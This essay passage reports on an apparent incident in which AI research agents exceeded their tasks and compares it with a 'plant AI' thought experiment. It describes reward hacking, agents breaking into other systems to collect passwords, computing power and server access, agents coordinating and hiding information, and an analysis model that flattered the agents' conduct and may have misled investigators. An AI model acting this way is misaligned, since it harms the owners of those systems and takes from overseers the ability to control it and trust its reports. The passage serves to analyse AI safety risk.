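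OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. Rewards like this teach a model that getting around a broken task is right, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI had also trained its models to keep working for a long time and to cooperate with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work.

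The plant AI harms people through the same mechanism that causes reward hacking, but on a much larger scale. It does so because its target leaves them out, whereas these agents' instructions stated the limit plainly. The agents seem to have treated that limit as another obstacle to a passing score.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that its customers use made them more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This suggests that clear instructions to stay within bounds greatly reduce such attacks, although OpenAI ran those experiments itself after the incident. METR also notes reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other developers' agents.

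METR's account has limits. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the investigators couldn't run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents. Because there were some 1,300 very long records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered the other 5%, to analyse them. METR found that it often adopted the agents' point of view and made their conduct look better than it was, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had sometimes misled them on purpose.

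### How close this comes to the plant AI

The incident supports the story's fifth claim, that resources are useful for almost any goal. Nobody told the agents to collect passwords, computing power or access to another company's servers. They did so because they thought these would help them pass a test. A reader's comment on an investigator's essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence gives a fair description of an instrumental goal. The reader suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful ways to do it.

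It also shows that a modest target can be unsafe. Each agent only had to pass its own task, which is more like an order for a fixed number of clips than an instruction to make as many as possible. A plant AI that is already 99% sure of filling its order has little reason to steal from a neighbour. But if it can't fill the order honestly, a theft with even a 1% chance of working is better by the AI's own standard. Owners who set targets that can't be met honestly could therefore give an AI with a limited goal the same incentive to steal as one with an unlimited goal.

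Survival played a much smaller part than it does in the story. The agents that volunteered for risky experiments damaged their own chances of success, and sometimes ended their own runs, to help the others. Their behavior shows that a group of agents can cause serious harm without each member trying to stay alive, but not that AI agents will always be indifferent to shutdown. A plant AI might sacrifice itself if it wanted clips from any source, but never if it counted only the clips it made itself.

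The agents built tools and shared discoveries, and METR thinks that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. But they didn't improve themselves in the sense the story requires, because the underlying models stayed the same and the agents didn't try to design a successor. They had no lasting independence either, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and on others they had broken into, and they lost access when people revoked their passwords. They also didn't try to remove people or take over their work.

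An investigator writing for Planned Obsolescence nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The way the attack ended partly supports that concern. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, though it doesn't know which. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but a week passed before it knew it had a reason to.
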